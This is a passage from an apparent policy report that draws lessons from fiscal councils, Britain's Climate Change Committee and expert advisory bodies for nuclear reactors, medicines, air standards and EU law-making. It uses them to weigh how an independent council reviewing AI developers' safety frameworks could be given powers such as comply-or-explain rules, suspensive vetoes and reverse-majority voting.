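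In *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2018), Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues used a 2016 list of 39 councils and focused on forecasting and on monitoring budget rules. Countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with their rules. But Beetsma and colleagues call this evidence "tentative", since many councils are new and they differ greatly. Of the roughly 55 councils that exist now, 18 prepare forecasts, as the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility does, while others only comment on the government's.

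Although there are more budget councils, governments still don't generally follow budget rules. The IMF (2025) reports that both the rules and the councils have become stronger since the pandemic, but that large deviations from the limits persist.

The hardest problem in this research is that countries choose whether to have a council, and a government that already wants to control its deficit has less to fear from one. Suppose ten careful countries have an average deficit of 2 percent of national income, and ten careless ones have an average of 4 percent. Eight of the careful countries and two of the careless ones set up councils, which have no effect. The countries with councils will then have an average deficit of 2.4 percent, and the others 3.6 percent. A researcher who compared the two groups could wrongly conclude that councils reduce deficits by 1.2 percentage points.

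European law reduces this problem a little. Most EU states signed a treaty on budget discipline after the financial crisis, which is why many councils monitor forecasts and fiscal rules, according to VoxEU. Some of these governments would presumably not have created a council by choice. But the treaty came when many deficits were unusually high and governments were already under pressure to cut them, so deficits would probably have fallen even without councils. A reluctant government can also satisfy a treaty by creating a weak council.

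Curtice and colleagues cite studies in which effective fiscal rules, monitored by a council, lower a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. They calculate that this would save Britain £37 billion to £55 billion a year. The studies measure the combined effect of the rules and the council, so the figure doesn't show what Britain would lose by abolishing the Office for Budget Responsibility and keeping the rules. The calculation also applies the lower interest rate to the whole national debt, although a government pays a new rate only on what it borrows or refinances.

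Comparing the OBR's forecasts with the Treasury's earlier ones avoids some of these difficulties. Hughes said that the OBR's have been more accurate and less biased for the first three years ahead, but further off for years four and five. The comparison may be unfair to the OBR, which faced a pandemic and an energy crisis. But it also wrongly expected productivity growth to recover to its old rate, and lowered this assumption five times after 2010, from slightly over 2 percent a year to 1 percent.

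The evidence that budget councils make forecasts less optimistic is fairly good, which makes sense because an independent forecaster gains nothing from an optimistic forecast. The evidence that they reduce deficits is much weaker, since ministers can still choose to borrow after seeing an unbiased forecast.

### Plans that cover several years

A safety framework resembles a medium-term plan more than a yearly budget, because the developer says now what it will do later. Such plans are easy to postpone and, when vague, hard to assess. In April 2026, a House of Lords committee warned that governments can meet Britain's debt target with promises they never carry out, because the target is always set three years ahead (WiredGov, *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*, 2026). In November 2026, the OBR told MPs that much of the latest budget wasn't detailed enough to assess accurately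 (Brusnahan, *OBR*, 2026).

The EU's 2024 budget rules are meant to make postponement harder. Each government submits a plan for four or five years with a limit on the growth of its net spending. Countries with high debts or deficits first receive a suggested spending path from the European Commission, and normally have four years to get their debt onto a credible downward course. They can have up to seven if they commit to reforms and investment. The member states jointly approve the plan, and the Commission then checks spending against it every year. A government can't revise its plan each autumn, only in limited circumstances such as a change of government.

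National fiscal councils have a modest role in this. A government may ask its council for an opinion on the economic forecasts behind the plan, and must do so from 2032. EU law also requires governments to follow certain opinions from their council on the national budget or explain publicly within two months why they haven't.

The European Fiscal Board, a group of five experts who advise the Commission, mostly reviews how the Commission and the member states have applied the EU's budget rules, including whether they treated similar countries alike. It also advises on budget policy for the euro area as a whole, but it doesn't approve national plans. Its reports have repeatedly criticised lenient enforcement, which a national council examining a single budget would be unlikely to notice. Separate expert bodies can therefore review a government's forecasts and the Commission's enforcement.

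### How Hungary replaced its council

Van Geest told British MPs that the way to kill a fiscal council is to leave it with too little money to do its work. Dismissing its head isn't the greatest danger, she said, because everyone would see it.

Hungary's first Fiscal Council started work in 2009 under György Kopits, a former IMF economist, with its own office of analysts. In 2010 it criticised the budget plans of Viktor Orbán's new government. Parliament then cut the council's funding and abolished its office, and Kopits and his colleagues lost their positions.

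The council that replaced it has far more power on paper. Under the constitution that took effect in 2012, parliament can't adopt a budget without the council's consent. While public debt is above half of national income, the council must refuse consent to any budget that doesn't reduce debt as a share of income. If no budget has passed by the end of March, the president may dissolve parliament and call an election. Chote told MPs that only one of the world's 55 fiscal councils can stall a budget, and Hungary's has that power.

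The council's three members are a chair appointed by the president, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office. All three owe their positions to the president or to parliament, so a party that dominates both can fill the whole council. The council did not block a budget in its first decade, perhaps because ministers wrote every budget to satisfy it, or perhaps because its members didn't want to obstruct the government whose majority had chosen them. But members appointed under one government could still be in office under the next and threaten a budget that voters had just supported.

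Hungary replaced a council that could analyse the budget with one that could veto it. The first council was useful because its staff could find problems and publish them, and the government's reaction suggests that this worked. A country designing a review council should protect the council's budget and staff before it considers adding a veto. Britain only partly protects its Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in this way. MPs must approve the appointment or dismissal of the OBR's leaders, but the OBR negotiates its funding with the Treasury, whose plans it examines.

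### Ambition and delivery in climate policy

Britain's Climate Change Committee comes closer to conducting an adequacy review than any fiscal council does, because it advises on how demanding a target should be. The Climate Change Act of 2008 created the committee and requires the government to limit the country's emissions over five-year periods. The government usually sets each limit about twelve years before the period begins.

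Before the government sets a limit on emissions, the committee recommends a level, taking into account climate science, technology and the cost to households and public finances. The government can choose another level but must publish its reasons, and Parliament votes on the limit. The committee then reports to Parliament every year on whether emissions are falling fast enough and whether policies exist to meet the limits already set. The government must reply to each report.

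The committee has been very successful at getting ambitious targets adopted. Governments of different parties set the first six limits at the levels it recommended. In May 2019 it advised that Britain should cut its net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament made this law within two months.

The UK Climate Change Committee's advice on how to meet emissions targets has had less effect than its advice on where to set them. In July 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the emissions cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. By then the High Court had twice ruled that the government's climate plans fell short of what the Climate Change Act requires.

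Timing may explain much of this gap. A minister who accepts a limit that begins in twelve years gets the credit now and leaves most of the burden to others. The yearly report, however, covers policies that the same minister has to defend and fund. Developers are in a similar position when they promise safeguards for a model that nobody has built yet. A regulator could easily mistake a strong target for a strong commitment, so a review council would need to check each promise again as its date approached.

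The committee's success with targets is also hard to interpret, because it may have persuaded ministers, recommended levels it expected them to accept, or supported ministers who already wanted those levels.

*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examines UK parliamentary debates and finds that politicians used the Committee on Climate Change mainly as a trusted source of information, and often cited it to argue for stronger climate policy. This is good evidence that the committee changed what politicians could credibly say. The study doesn't measure how much the committee's influence reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and no study can observe what would have happened if Britain had passed the Climate Change Act without creating a committee.

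### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments and their critics largely agree on how to measure a budget deficit, so outside economists could estimate the American tax bill's effect on the deficit and compare their results with the CBO's. There is no similar agreement on how to measure AI developers' safety frameworks, and different organisations can give the same framework very different scores. Outsiders also usually can't repeat a developer's tests without the developer's permission.

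The OBR also gets information more easily. Tom Josephs, who helps to run it, told the MPs that fiscal councils which only comment on a government's forecast struggle to get information and are often ignored. The Treasury has to cooperate because it needs the OBR's numbers to write a budget. A developer would have a similar reason to cooperate only if the regulator couldn't approve its framework without the council's opinion.

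Governments also have to produce a budget every year, so a council can plan its staffing around the schedule and has a chance to learn from each forecast. But AI developers revise their safety frameworks whenever they choose.

Everyone can eventually see how much a government borrowed, and official statistics report Britain's greenhouse gas emissions. Even with new figures every few months, the Office for Budget Responsibility took fifteen years to lower its productivity assumption to 1 percent. A review council judging the risk of a rare catastrophe would have no such figures to check its judgments against.

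Investors can punish a government that ignores its budget council because they expect to lose money on its bonds, as they may have done in 2022. They have less reason to punish an AI developer whose risks fall mostly on other people, so a regulator would have to apply that pressure.

The comparison with budget and climate councils works best for commitments that have a deadline and a result outsiders can check. A council could report each year on whether a developer had hired the security staff it promised or fixed the jailbreaks it knew about, much as the Climate Change Committee reports on missing policies. The comparison is much less useful for judging whether a threshold for catastrophic risk is in the right place.

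## What expert committees have achieved in nuclear, medicines and air regulation

Unlike budget and climate councils, which mostly examine governments, a review council would examine companies. For decades, outside experts have publicly advised the American regulators of nuclear reactors and medicines on companies' evidence. Outside experts also publicly advise the American air pollution regulator on its own standards, and the European Commission has a board that checks the evidence behind its draft laws. All four advisory bodies give their opinion before the decision, which makes them the closest precedents for a review council.

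| Body | What starts a review | When it gives its opinion | What the public sees | What the decision-maker must do in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (US) | By law, any application to build or operate a commercial reactor | Before the regulator's staff finish their safety evaluation | The report and most meetings | Staff publish a response to each set of recommendations |
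| Drug advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (US) | Usually the agency's own choice | During the agency's review | Briefing papers, the meeting and any vote | Within 90 days, tell those affected what it has decided or why it hasn't |
| Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (US) | A review of each national air standard, due every five years | Before the agency proposes a standard | Meetings and letters of advice | Explain any important departure from the advice |
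| Regulatory Scrutiny Board (EU) | A draft impact assessment for a planned law | Before the commissioners consider the plan | The opinion, once the Commission adopts the proposal | Revise the assessment after a negative opinion |

### How the reactor committee's reports became public

In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had a committee of safety advisers who reported to it in private. The committee wrote that it didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The commission granted a conditional permit anyway, by three votes to one. It refused to show the report to Michigan's governor, and offered it only in confidence to the congressional committee that oversaw the commission's work.

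Congress wrote the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into law in 1957 (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*). The committee had to review every application to build or operate a commercial reactor, and its report had to be made public unless it contained classified information. The Atomic Energy Commission had objected that publication might make the experts less candid, but congressional staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change their findings because the public could read them. An insurance executive who supported the bill worried that public controversy would discourage people from serving on the committee.

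People could raise both objections to a review council. The reactor committee has published its reports for almost seventy years and still recruits experienced engineers, so neither problem seems to have stopped it from working.

### What the committee changed

The committee has up to 15 part-time members and now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975. NRC staff check an application chapter by chapter against the rules and draft a safety evaluation, while the committee looks at whether the plant as a whole is safe. If the committee recommends a change, the staff publish what they will do in response or why they disagree, and the commissioners settle any dispute.

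Some of the committee's reports clearly changed reactors. In 1959 it refused to say that a new type of reactor at Piqua, Ohio, was safe enough without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 1964 its concern that control rods could shoot out of the core at the Connecticut Yankee plant led to design changes in large reactors.

In 2020 the committee concluded that the company NuScale could build and run the small reactor it had designed without undue risk, but listed several problems it wanted to look at again. One was that the cooling water might lose too much of its boron, which absorbs neutrons, and let the nuclear reaction restart after a shutdown. By the time NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version in 2022, it had changed the design to deal with these problems.

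The committee reported that the NRC had fully implemented, or would fully implement, about 85 percent of its recommendations from the 2023 financial year, and the rest in part. The committee did this count itself, and counted a small correction to a document the same as a new containment system. But the staff have usually written a draft before they see the committee's report, so anyone can compare the draft with the final version, and few other advisory bodies leave such a clear record of what they changed.

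Many reviews changed nothing. Of the six early permits for reactor sites that Bowen and colleagues examined, the committee recommended action on only one. It wanted the NRC's staff to say more about the danger to the Grand Gulf site from explosions on passing ships on the Mississippi, and the staff asked the applicant for further analysis. (Richard Meserve, one of the three authors, used to chair the NRC, so he may be inclined to value the committee. The authors do accept that it could skip many routine reviews.)

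### Why a high rate of agreement proves little

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. It can ask a committee of doctors, statisticians and other experts to discuss a drug in public and vote on questions such as whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The vote doesn't bind the agency. Federal law requires the agency to document the reasons for its decision, but not to respond publicly to each of the committee's points.

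*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 committee meetings that included votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22 percent of cases. In three-quarters of these disagreements, the agency was stricter than its advisers, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

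The likely explanation is that the FDA can ask the company for another study and put off its decision, whereas a committee has to vote on the evidence it has on the day, as BioWorld reports from the same research. The pattern was different for safety measures on drugs already on sale, where the FDA departed from 13 of 27 votes, mostly by not taking action that the committee had recommended. So the agency tended to want more certainty than its advisers before approving a new drug or adding a new warning.

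A later study, Daval, Teng and colleagues' *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), covers 409 meetings on medicines from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88 percent of the votes. When a committee voted for a new drug, the agency approved it in 142 of 147 cases.

A high rate of agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees doesn't show that the agency follows their advice. Both read the same trial results, so they would often agree even if the agency ignored the committee's vote. Suppose the evidence is clear for 76 drugs out of 100, and both reach the obvious answer. If they decide the other 24 independently, as if each tossed a coin, they will agree on about 12 of them. They would then agree on about 88 of the 100 drugs, even though the committee had no influence.

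Now suppose the evidence is clear for only 60 drugs. The agency follows the committee on 16 of the remaining 40 and decides the last 24 independently, again agreeing with the committee on 12. The total is still 88, but this time the committee determined the outcome for 16 drugs. We can't tell from the published rate which of these cases is real.

FDA staff can also influence the committee, because members read the staff's analysis before they vote. When the FDA's decision differs from the vote, the agency isn't always rejecting the advice. According to RAPS, Daval and colleagues noted that many approvals after a negative vote came years later, when the company may have had new evidence.

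To measure influence, researchers would need to know what the agency intended to do before the vote. A law on AI could require the regulator's staff to record a provisional view of a developer's framework before hearing from the council, and to seal it until the final decision. If the regulator regularly moved towards the council's opinion, that would be much better evidence of influence than a high rate of agreement. However, officials might become attached to their first view, which hearing the council first should prevent.

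A committee can also have influence when the regulator departs from its vote. In the FDA's most disputed departure, it approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, in June 2021, although ten of the eleven committee members had voted against it. Several members resigned, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

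Medicare reviewed the evidence itself, so the committee was not solely responsible for the outcome. But insurers and doctors had already learned from the committee's public vote that the approval was doubtful. A council's opinion on an AI developer could likewise matter to insurers, large customers or foreign regulators even when the domestic regulator rejects it.

### Who decides what the experts see

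Before the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either refer the drug to a committee or give a written summary of its reasons for not doing so. This resembles a comply-or-explain rule, but it applies to asking for advice instead of following it. It has not kept the committees busy. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* reports that the agency had referred 55 percent of the new drugs it approved in 2010 and 59 percent of those it approved in 2011, but only 8 percent in 2020 and 6 percent in 2021. (Public Citizen campaigns for stricter drug regulation, but the figures come from research that Daval and others published in the journal *Health Affairs*. One of the other authors, Aaron Kesselheim, was among those who resigned over Aduhelm.)

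The total number of FDA committee meetings also fell, from 50 in 2012 to 8 in 2021, according to AJMC (2024). The FDA still followed the advice it received about as consistently as before, so the rate of agreement can stay high even when a committee loses most of its role.

The figures don't show that the agency was avoiding criticism, since more of the later drugs may have been easy cases. Nobody knows how the committees would have voted on the drugs they never saw. But Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* explains that the division reviewing a drug usually decides whether to hold a meeting. This means the officials who would have to defend their analysis at a public meeting are usually the ones who decide whether to hold it.

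The reactor committee has had stronger protection because the law requires it to review each application, but that protection is now in doubt. In May 2025 President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* directed the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law allows. It also directed the committee to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

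The NRC soon exempted two plants seeking licence extensions, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, from its rule that the committee reviews such requests, citing the order. Bowen and colleagues call this poor regulatory practice, although they also think most extensions no longer need committee review. The committee had reviewed all 89 extensions that the NRC's staff approved up to July 2025, and the process had become routine.

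On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that makes the narrower role permanent. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC will no longer have to send the committee applications to extend licences. The committee will also lose its regular reviews of the agency's safety research and its right to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December.

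The NRC expects to save at most about $390,000 a year, roughly 7 percent of what the committee cost in 2023. This seems a weak reason to remove the committee's right to raise a subject and get an answer.

A bill in Congress, the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, would go further by having the committee review a licence application only if the NRC asked it to. The bill's sponsor, Representative Diana Harshbarger, argues that the experts should spend their time on important questions "instead of duplicating work the NRC has already done" (statement from her office, *Harshbarger's Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act Advances Through Energy and Commerce Committee*, 2026). The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not yet acted on it.

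Opponents mostly accept the narrower focus but object to the committee losing the ability to examine issues on its own initiative. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited the cooling weakness at NuScale and a corrosion issue in the Hermes 2 reactor as problems the committee had found for itself, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026).

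A lawyer for the reactor maker General Electric had foreseen this dispute in 1962. He wanted fewer compulsory reviews, but told Congress that the committee should choose which ones to drop. If the NRC's predecessor and its staff chose, he argued, people would doubt whether the committee was an effective check on them. Bowen and colleagues recommend the same solution today. They add that the commissioners have become easier to influence, because the president dismissed one of them without cause in 2025.

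The FDA's experience supports the lawyer's argument. An agency that can choose when to ask for advice may ask less and less, even if it has to explain its choice in writing. A review council would do better if a fixed list of events triggered its reviews and the council itself could decline routine cases.

### Who chooses the experts

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The seven members of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advise the agency on whether each limit protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. If the agency proposes a limit that differs from the advice in an important respect, it must explain why.

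The committee usually recommends a range, which leaves the head of the agency some room for a policy judgement but lets anyone see when the agency has gone outside that range. One example is the yearly limit for fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs.

| EPA decision | Committee's advice (micrograms per cubic metre) | Limit the EPA chose |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 to 14 | 15 |
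| 2012 | 11 to 13 | 12 |
| 2020 | Most members: keep the limit at 12 | 12 |
| 2024 | Most members: 8 to 10 | 9 |

The EPA and the committee disagreed only in 2006, when the agency kept a weaker limit even though it had to explain why. A federal court later sent that decision back. The EPA also chose a weaker limit for ozone in 2008, setting it at 0.075 parts per million after the committee had unanimously recommended between 0.060 and 0.070. The members then wrote to say that they did not consider the new limit protective enough.

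The 2020 agreement is the most revealing case because the agency had already changed the committee's membership. In October 2017 the agency's head, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on its advisory committees. He said this would protect the committees' independence, but it excluded many university researchers and left scientists with industry funding eligible. By the end of 2018 the agency had replaced most of the committee and dismissed a larger panel of specialists who had been helping the committee with fine particles.

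The new committee told the EPA in April 2019 that it needed the dismissed panel back, or one with similar expertise. The EPA gave it a pool of consultants instead. Members of the dismissed panel then met on their own and recommended a limit between 8 and 10. The new committee could not reach a consensus, but most of its members supported the existing limit, and the EPA kept it.

In 2021 the Biden administration dismissed all seven members of the EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee and appointed a new committee. Most of its members recommended an annual limit on fine particles of 8 to 10 micrograms per cubic meter, and the EPA chose 9. In January 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, the agency dismissed the committee's members again.

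Some of the change in advice reflects new research, but the old panel and the official committee reached different conclusions from much the same evidence in 2019, so the choice of members clearly mattered. A count of how often regulators and their committees agree would include 2020 as a success for expert advice.

A government that must explain why it rejects advice has a reason to appoint advisers who will agree with it, and the stronger the duty to explain, the stronger that reason. A review council with a comply-or-explain rule would therefore need fixed terms and limits on dismissal more than a council whose advice can be ignored without explanation. Rules on conflicts of interest also need care, because most people who can test frontier models have worked with a developer or a government, and a government could remove most of its critics by banning only one of these groups.

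### A board that can send proposals back

The European Commission set up its Regulatory Scrutiny Board in 2015. Before the Commission proposes an important law, officials write an impact assessment, which compares the options and estimates their costs and benefits. The board judges the quality of the assessment and leaves the choice of policy to the commissioners. It is less independent than the American committees because some of its members are Commission officials and the others are outside experts the Commission hires for a fixed term.

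The board's opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After a negative opinion, officials normally have to revise the assessment and resubmit it before the proposal can move forward. The board gave a negative first opinion on a little over 40 percent of assessments in 2016 and 2017, and on 28 percent in 2018. Officials know that a poor assessment can delay their proposal, so they have a reason to improve it that a purely advisory report wouldn't give them.

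The AI Act went through this procedure. The board discussed the draft assessment on 16 December 2020 and rejected it. The officials revised it substantially, the board approved the new version on 21 March 2021, and the Commission proposed the law a month later. The rejection therefore delayed the proposal by about three months. The law's main duties for general-purpose models began more than four years after the proposal.

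A proposal can still go ahead after a second negative opinion. Under the Commission's rules for its 2019 to 2024 term, only one of its vice-presidents could then put the plan before the commissioners, who decided whether to proceed. This happened with a law that makes large companies check their suppliers for human rights abuses and environmental damage. The board rejected the assessment in May 2021 and again that November. The Commission still proposed the law in February 2022, but left out small and medium-sized companies and cut back the planned duties of company directors.

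The proposal changed after the criticism, which is better evidence of influence than an agreement rate. It isn't conclusive, because business groups had also lobbied against the proposal.

The Commission can also avoid the board by not writing an impact assessment, much as the FDA can avoid its committees by not inviting them. In February 2025 the Commission cited urgency when it proposed weakening the same law on suppliers without writing an assessment. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, later criticised how the Commission had prepared this and other urgent proposals. A review council would be harder to avoid if its review were triggered by a step that developers can't skip, such as filing a framework before releasing a model.

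### What the reviews cost in time

Companies often complain that expert committees cause delays, and Bowen and colleagues measured the delay for reactors by counting the time between the NRC staff's advanced draft and the committee's report. For eight licences to build and operate reactors, this averaged 2.5 months, or about 3 percent of the 85 months from the NRC's acceptance of an application to the licence. For two recent construction permits, the share was about 11 percent because the whole process was much shorter.

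These figures leave out the work of preparing for meetings and answering questions, for which nobody has published figures. In some cases the true delay may have been smaller, because staff needed time to finish their evaluation even when the committee recommended nothing.

The direct cost is modest. In 2023 the committee spent $5.4 million and wrote 22 reports, or about $245,000 per report. Almost three-quarters of the money paid for 23 full-time staff. The outside members cost only about $70,000 each, because the law limits them to 130 working days a year. A council on AI would probably have to pay more, given what AI engineers earn.

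The low percentages don't apply to AI. A 2.5-month delay hardly matters to a company that waits seven years for a reactor licence, but it would take up more than 40 percent of the release cycle for a developer that releases a new model every six months.

The reactor committee has recently found ways to work faster. It used to start its main review after the staff had finished theirs, which added the full length of its review to the total. In the transcript of the NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), Douglas Weaver, an NRC commissioner who had also worked in the industry, said people saw this as running a gauntlet. The committee now begins as soon as the NRC accepts an application. One member first identifies what is new in a design, and the others challenge the list. For parts the committee has reviewed before, it checks only how they fit into the new plant.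 Repeating a design can also shorten the review. For Hermes 2, the second of the two construction permits that Bowen and colleagues studied, the time from draft to report was 1.4 months, down from 3.1 months for the first Hermes reactor.

A review council could copy much of this. It could start reviewing when a developer begins testing a model, and look closely only at the thresholds and safeguards that have changed since the last review.

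When a committee works alongside the staff, however, the public may learn less about disagreements they settle in private. The reactor committee now meets the staff informally and in private at the start to see whether both have noticed the same issues, and a phone call sometimes replaces a public meeting. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, told the commissioners that the committee still makes independent decisions but is "not a gate that you have to go through". He described it as part of one team with the staff and listed the executive order among its constraints.

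In at least one case, the committee and the NRC's staff remained in disagreement. The committee objected when a company wanted to depart from accepted design standards in a new type of reactor with no operating experience. The company had also declared all its design criteria confidential, so members could read them on a screen but couldn't discuss them in the open meeting. Dave Petti, the vice-chairman, called the resulting report one of the most difficult the committee had ever written. AI developers would have at least as many secrets to protect, so a review council would need the power to reject excessive confidentiality claims before its review begins.

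Petti also worried that NRC staff would feel pressure to accept incomplete applications and then run out of time, since the agency aims to finish its reviews within 18 months of accepting an application. A law that gave a review council eight weeks would create the same pressure unless the council could delay the start of that period until the developer had supplied the evidence.

Reviews of air standards run late because they have no effective deadline. The EPA should review the standards every five years, but its 1997 and 2006 decisions on fine particles were nine years apart, and those in 2012 and 2020 were eight years apart. Demanding advice can lengthen the wait. In 2023 most members of the air committee recommended a much stricter limit for ozone, and the EPA responded by starting a new review, which left the 2015 limit in force. Delay favoured the polluters, because the old limit applied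 in the meantime. By contrast, a company can't go ahead with a new reactor or medicine until the regulator decides, so it has a strong reason to answer the experts' questions quickly.

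## How review powers and veto rules can be set

A law on a review council must also specify what happens to a developer's framework while the council deliberates and after it objects, because these rules determine who gains from delay.

### Five degrees of power

The table lists the powers a law could give the council, from weakest to strongest, and who would probably be blamed for a mistake under each. A "plan" is a framework, or a change to one, that a developer has filed. In the first four rows, the council has objected to the plan.

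| Power | Effect of an objection | Blame if an inadequate plan goes ahead | Blame if an adequate plan is held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The regulator may ignore it | Regulator | Regulator |
| Comply or explain | The regulator follows it or publishes its reasons | Regulator, with its reasons on record | Mostly the regulator, which can point to the advice |
| Suspensive veto | The decision waits for a fixed period or goes back once | Regulator, for proceeding after the wait | Council, for the length of the wait |
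| Objection that stands unless overridden | The plan stops unless a large majority of the regulator's board votes to let it through | The board members who voted to override | Council, and the board members who declined to override |
| Binding veto | The plan stops until the council changes its mind | Council, for not objecting | Council alone |

Fear of blame would push a council with a strong veto mostly towards leniency, at least until the first disaster. A developer whose plan is stuck complains at once and can say what each week costs, whereas if the council lets a weak plan through, nothing may happen for years. Hungary's budget council, which didn't use its binding veto in its first decade, may be an example, though its members also owed their posts to the governing majority. A council risks much less by giving an opinion, so it can be frank.

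A suspensive veto is most useful when better evidence is expected during the delay. If nobody learns anything new in that time, the same people will repeat the same argument a few weeks later. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has something close to a suspensive veto, since officials normally have to revise an assessment that it rejects.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent team inside each developer with binding power to halt actions on a short published list, such as starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that without such a power, an evaluator with a desk at the company and a right to publish is only an auditor. Bank supervisors can move from a question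 to a warning to an order, and banks take the questions seriously because they know an order could follow.

A binding veto is easier to defend when the list of conditions that trigger it is short and known to everyone beforehand. But whoever writes the list then has much of the power, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that someone could word it so that nothing ever triggers a veto.

### The EU's reverse majority rule

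EU governments should keep their deficits below 3 percent of national income. If a country doesn't correct an excess, the European Commission proposes a penalty. Under a rule in place since 2011, the proposal stands unless EU finance ministers override it.

Before 2011, EU ministers had to approve each penalty under the Stability and Growth Pact by a qualified majority, which then meant about 74 percent of the weighted votes, from countries with at least 62 percent of the population. Seng and Biesenbender (2012), in *Reforming the Stability and Growth Pact in Times of Crisis*, show that two large countries could therefore block a penalty together. In 2003 France and Germany gathered enough votes to stop the Commission's proposals against them. The Commission had opened 36 deficit procedures since 1999, and none had ended in a fine.

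The reform reversed the voting rule, so that a fine takes effect unless ministers vote to reject it. Under the chapter *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, once ministers find that a euro country has failed to act on its deficit, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2 percent of the country's GDP. Ministers then have 10 days to reject the fine by qualified majority. According to a summary from the European Parliament, the aim was to trigger sanctions "more automatically". Seng and Biesenbender calculated that at least eight of the 16 voting countries would now have to vote together to stop a fine, and as many as 15 if the smallest countries led the opposition.

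Christine Lagarde, then France's finance minister, had opposed automatic penalties on the grounds that "the fate of a country cannot be left in the hands of experts alone". She needn't have worried. Sacher (2021), in *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, looks at three occasions when a fine was possible:

- In 2013 ministers found that Belgium had not taken effective action, but the Commission didn't recommend a fine.
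- In 2015 France avoided even the finding.
- In 2016 the Commission recommended that ministers cancel the fines for Spain and Portugal.

Sacher interviewed 22 European and national officials and concluded that the Commission thought punishment inappropriate, so it read the rules as flexibly as it could.

Portugal's case is the most instructive because a rule designed to make fines automatic instead made the cancellation of one automatic. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) gives the fine due as €358,738,200. It finds that no exceptional economic circumstances justified a reduction and that the fine was too small to hinder correcting the deficit. It then cancels the fine because of Portugal's earlier budget cuts and its promises of further measures and reforms. The Portugal News reported that ministers had until midnight on a Monday to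 object and that the Commission's proposal passed automatically because no qualified majority did.

The reform made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but it also moved the lobbying to the European Commission, which proposes fines. Gros (2016), in *The second death of the Stability Pact*, cites reports that Germany's finance minister personally lobbied several commissioners not to impose the fines. According to a single source in Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes cancelling sanctions against Spain and Portugal*, six commissioners had wanted at least token penalties, and the Commission's president suspended the meeting to settle the dispute. Gros contrasts this with 2003, when the Commission stayed united and ministers had to vote down its proposal in public.

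No euro country has yet been fined for doing too little about its deficit (Ionescu, 2026, *Din cauza deficitului bugetar, Bulgaria riscă să bifeze o premieră negativă*), but the first fine may now be close. In November 2026 the Commission asked ministers to find that Bulgaria had not done enough. That finding would trigger a fine of up to 0.02 percent of GDP (BNT, *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance*), a tenth of the 2011 rate. Ministers are due to decide on 11 December.

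Suppose an AI regulator has five commissioners, and the review council objects to a developer's framework. Under an ordinary majority rule, three commissioners have to vote to uphold the objection. A reverse rule might instead let the objection take effect unless four of the five vote to override it within 28 days and publish their reasons. Two commissioners could then keep it in place by declining to override it. Abstentions and empty seats would no longer help the developer, which matters if a government is slow to fill vacancies.

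The commissioners would have less reason to be lenient than the finance ministers, because they don't develop AI models, while any minister who votes for a fine knows that their own country may be next. The lobbying would probably move to the council. A law could make this less rewarding by requiring the council to vote on every plan and publish the count, so that it couldn't protect a developer by not making a proposal. The law should also make only objections automatic. If the council wants to waive a requirement, the commissioners should have to vote to approve the waiver. Otherwise, a developer could get the same result as Portugal.

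### When blocking is worth it

Whoever holds the power has to decide how sure to be before using it. Let p be the probability that a commitment is inadequate, L the harm that blocking it would then avoid, and D the cost of blocking it if it is in fact adequate. Blocking makes sense when

pL > (1 − p)D

which is the same as p > D/(L + D).

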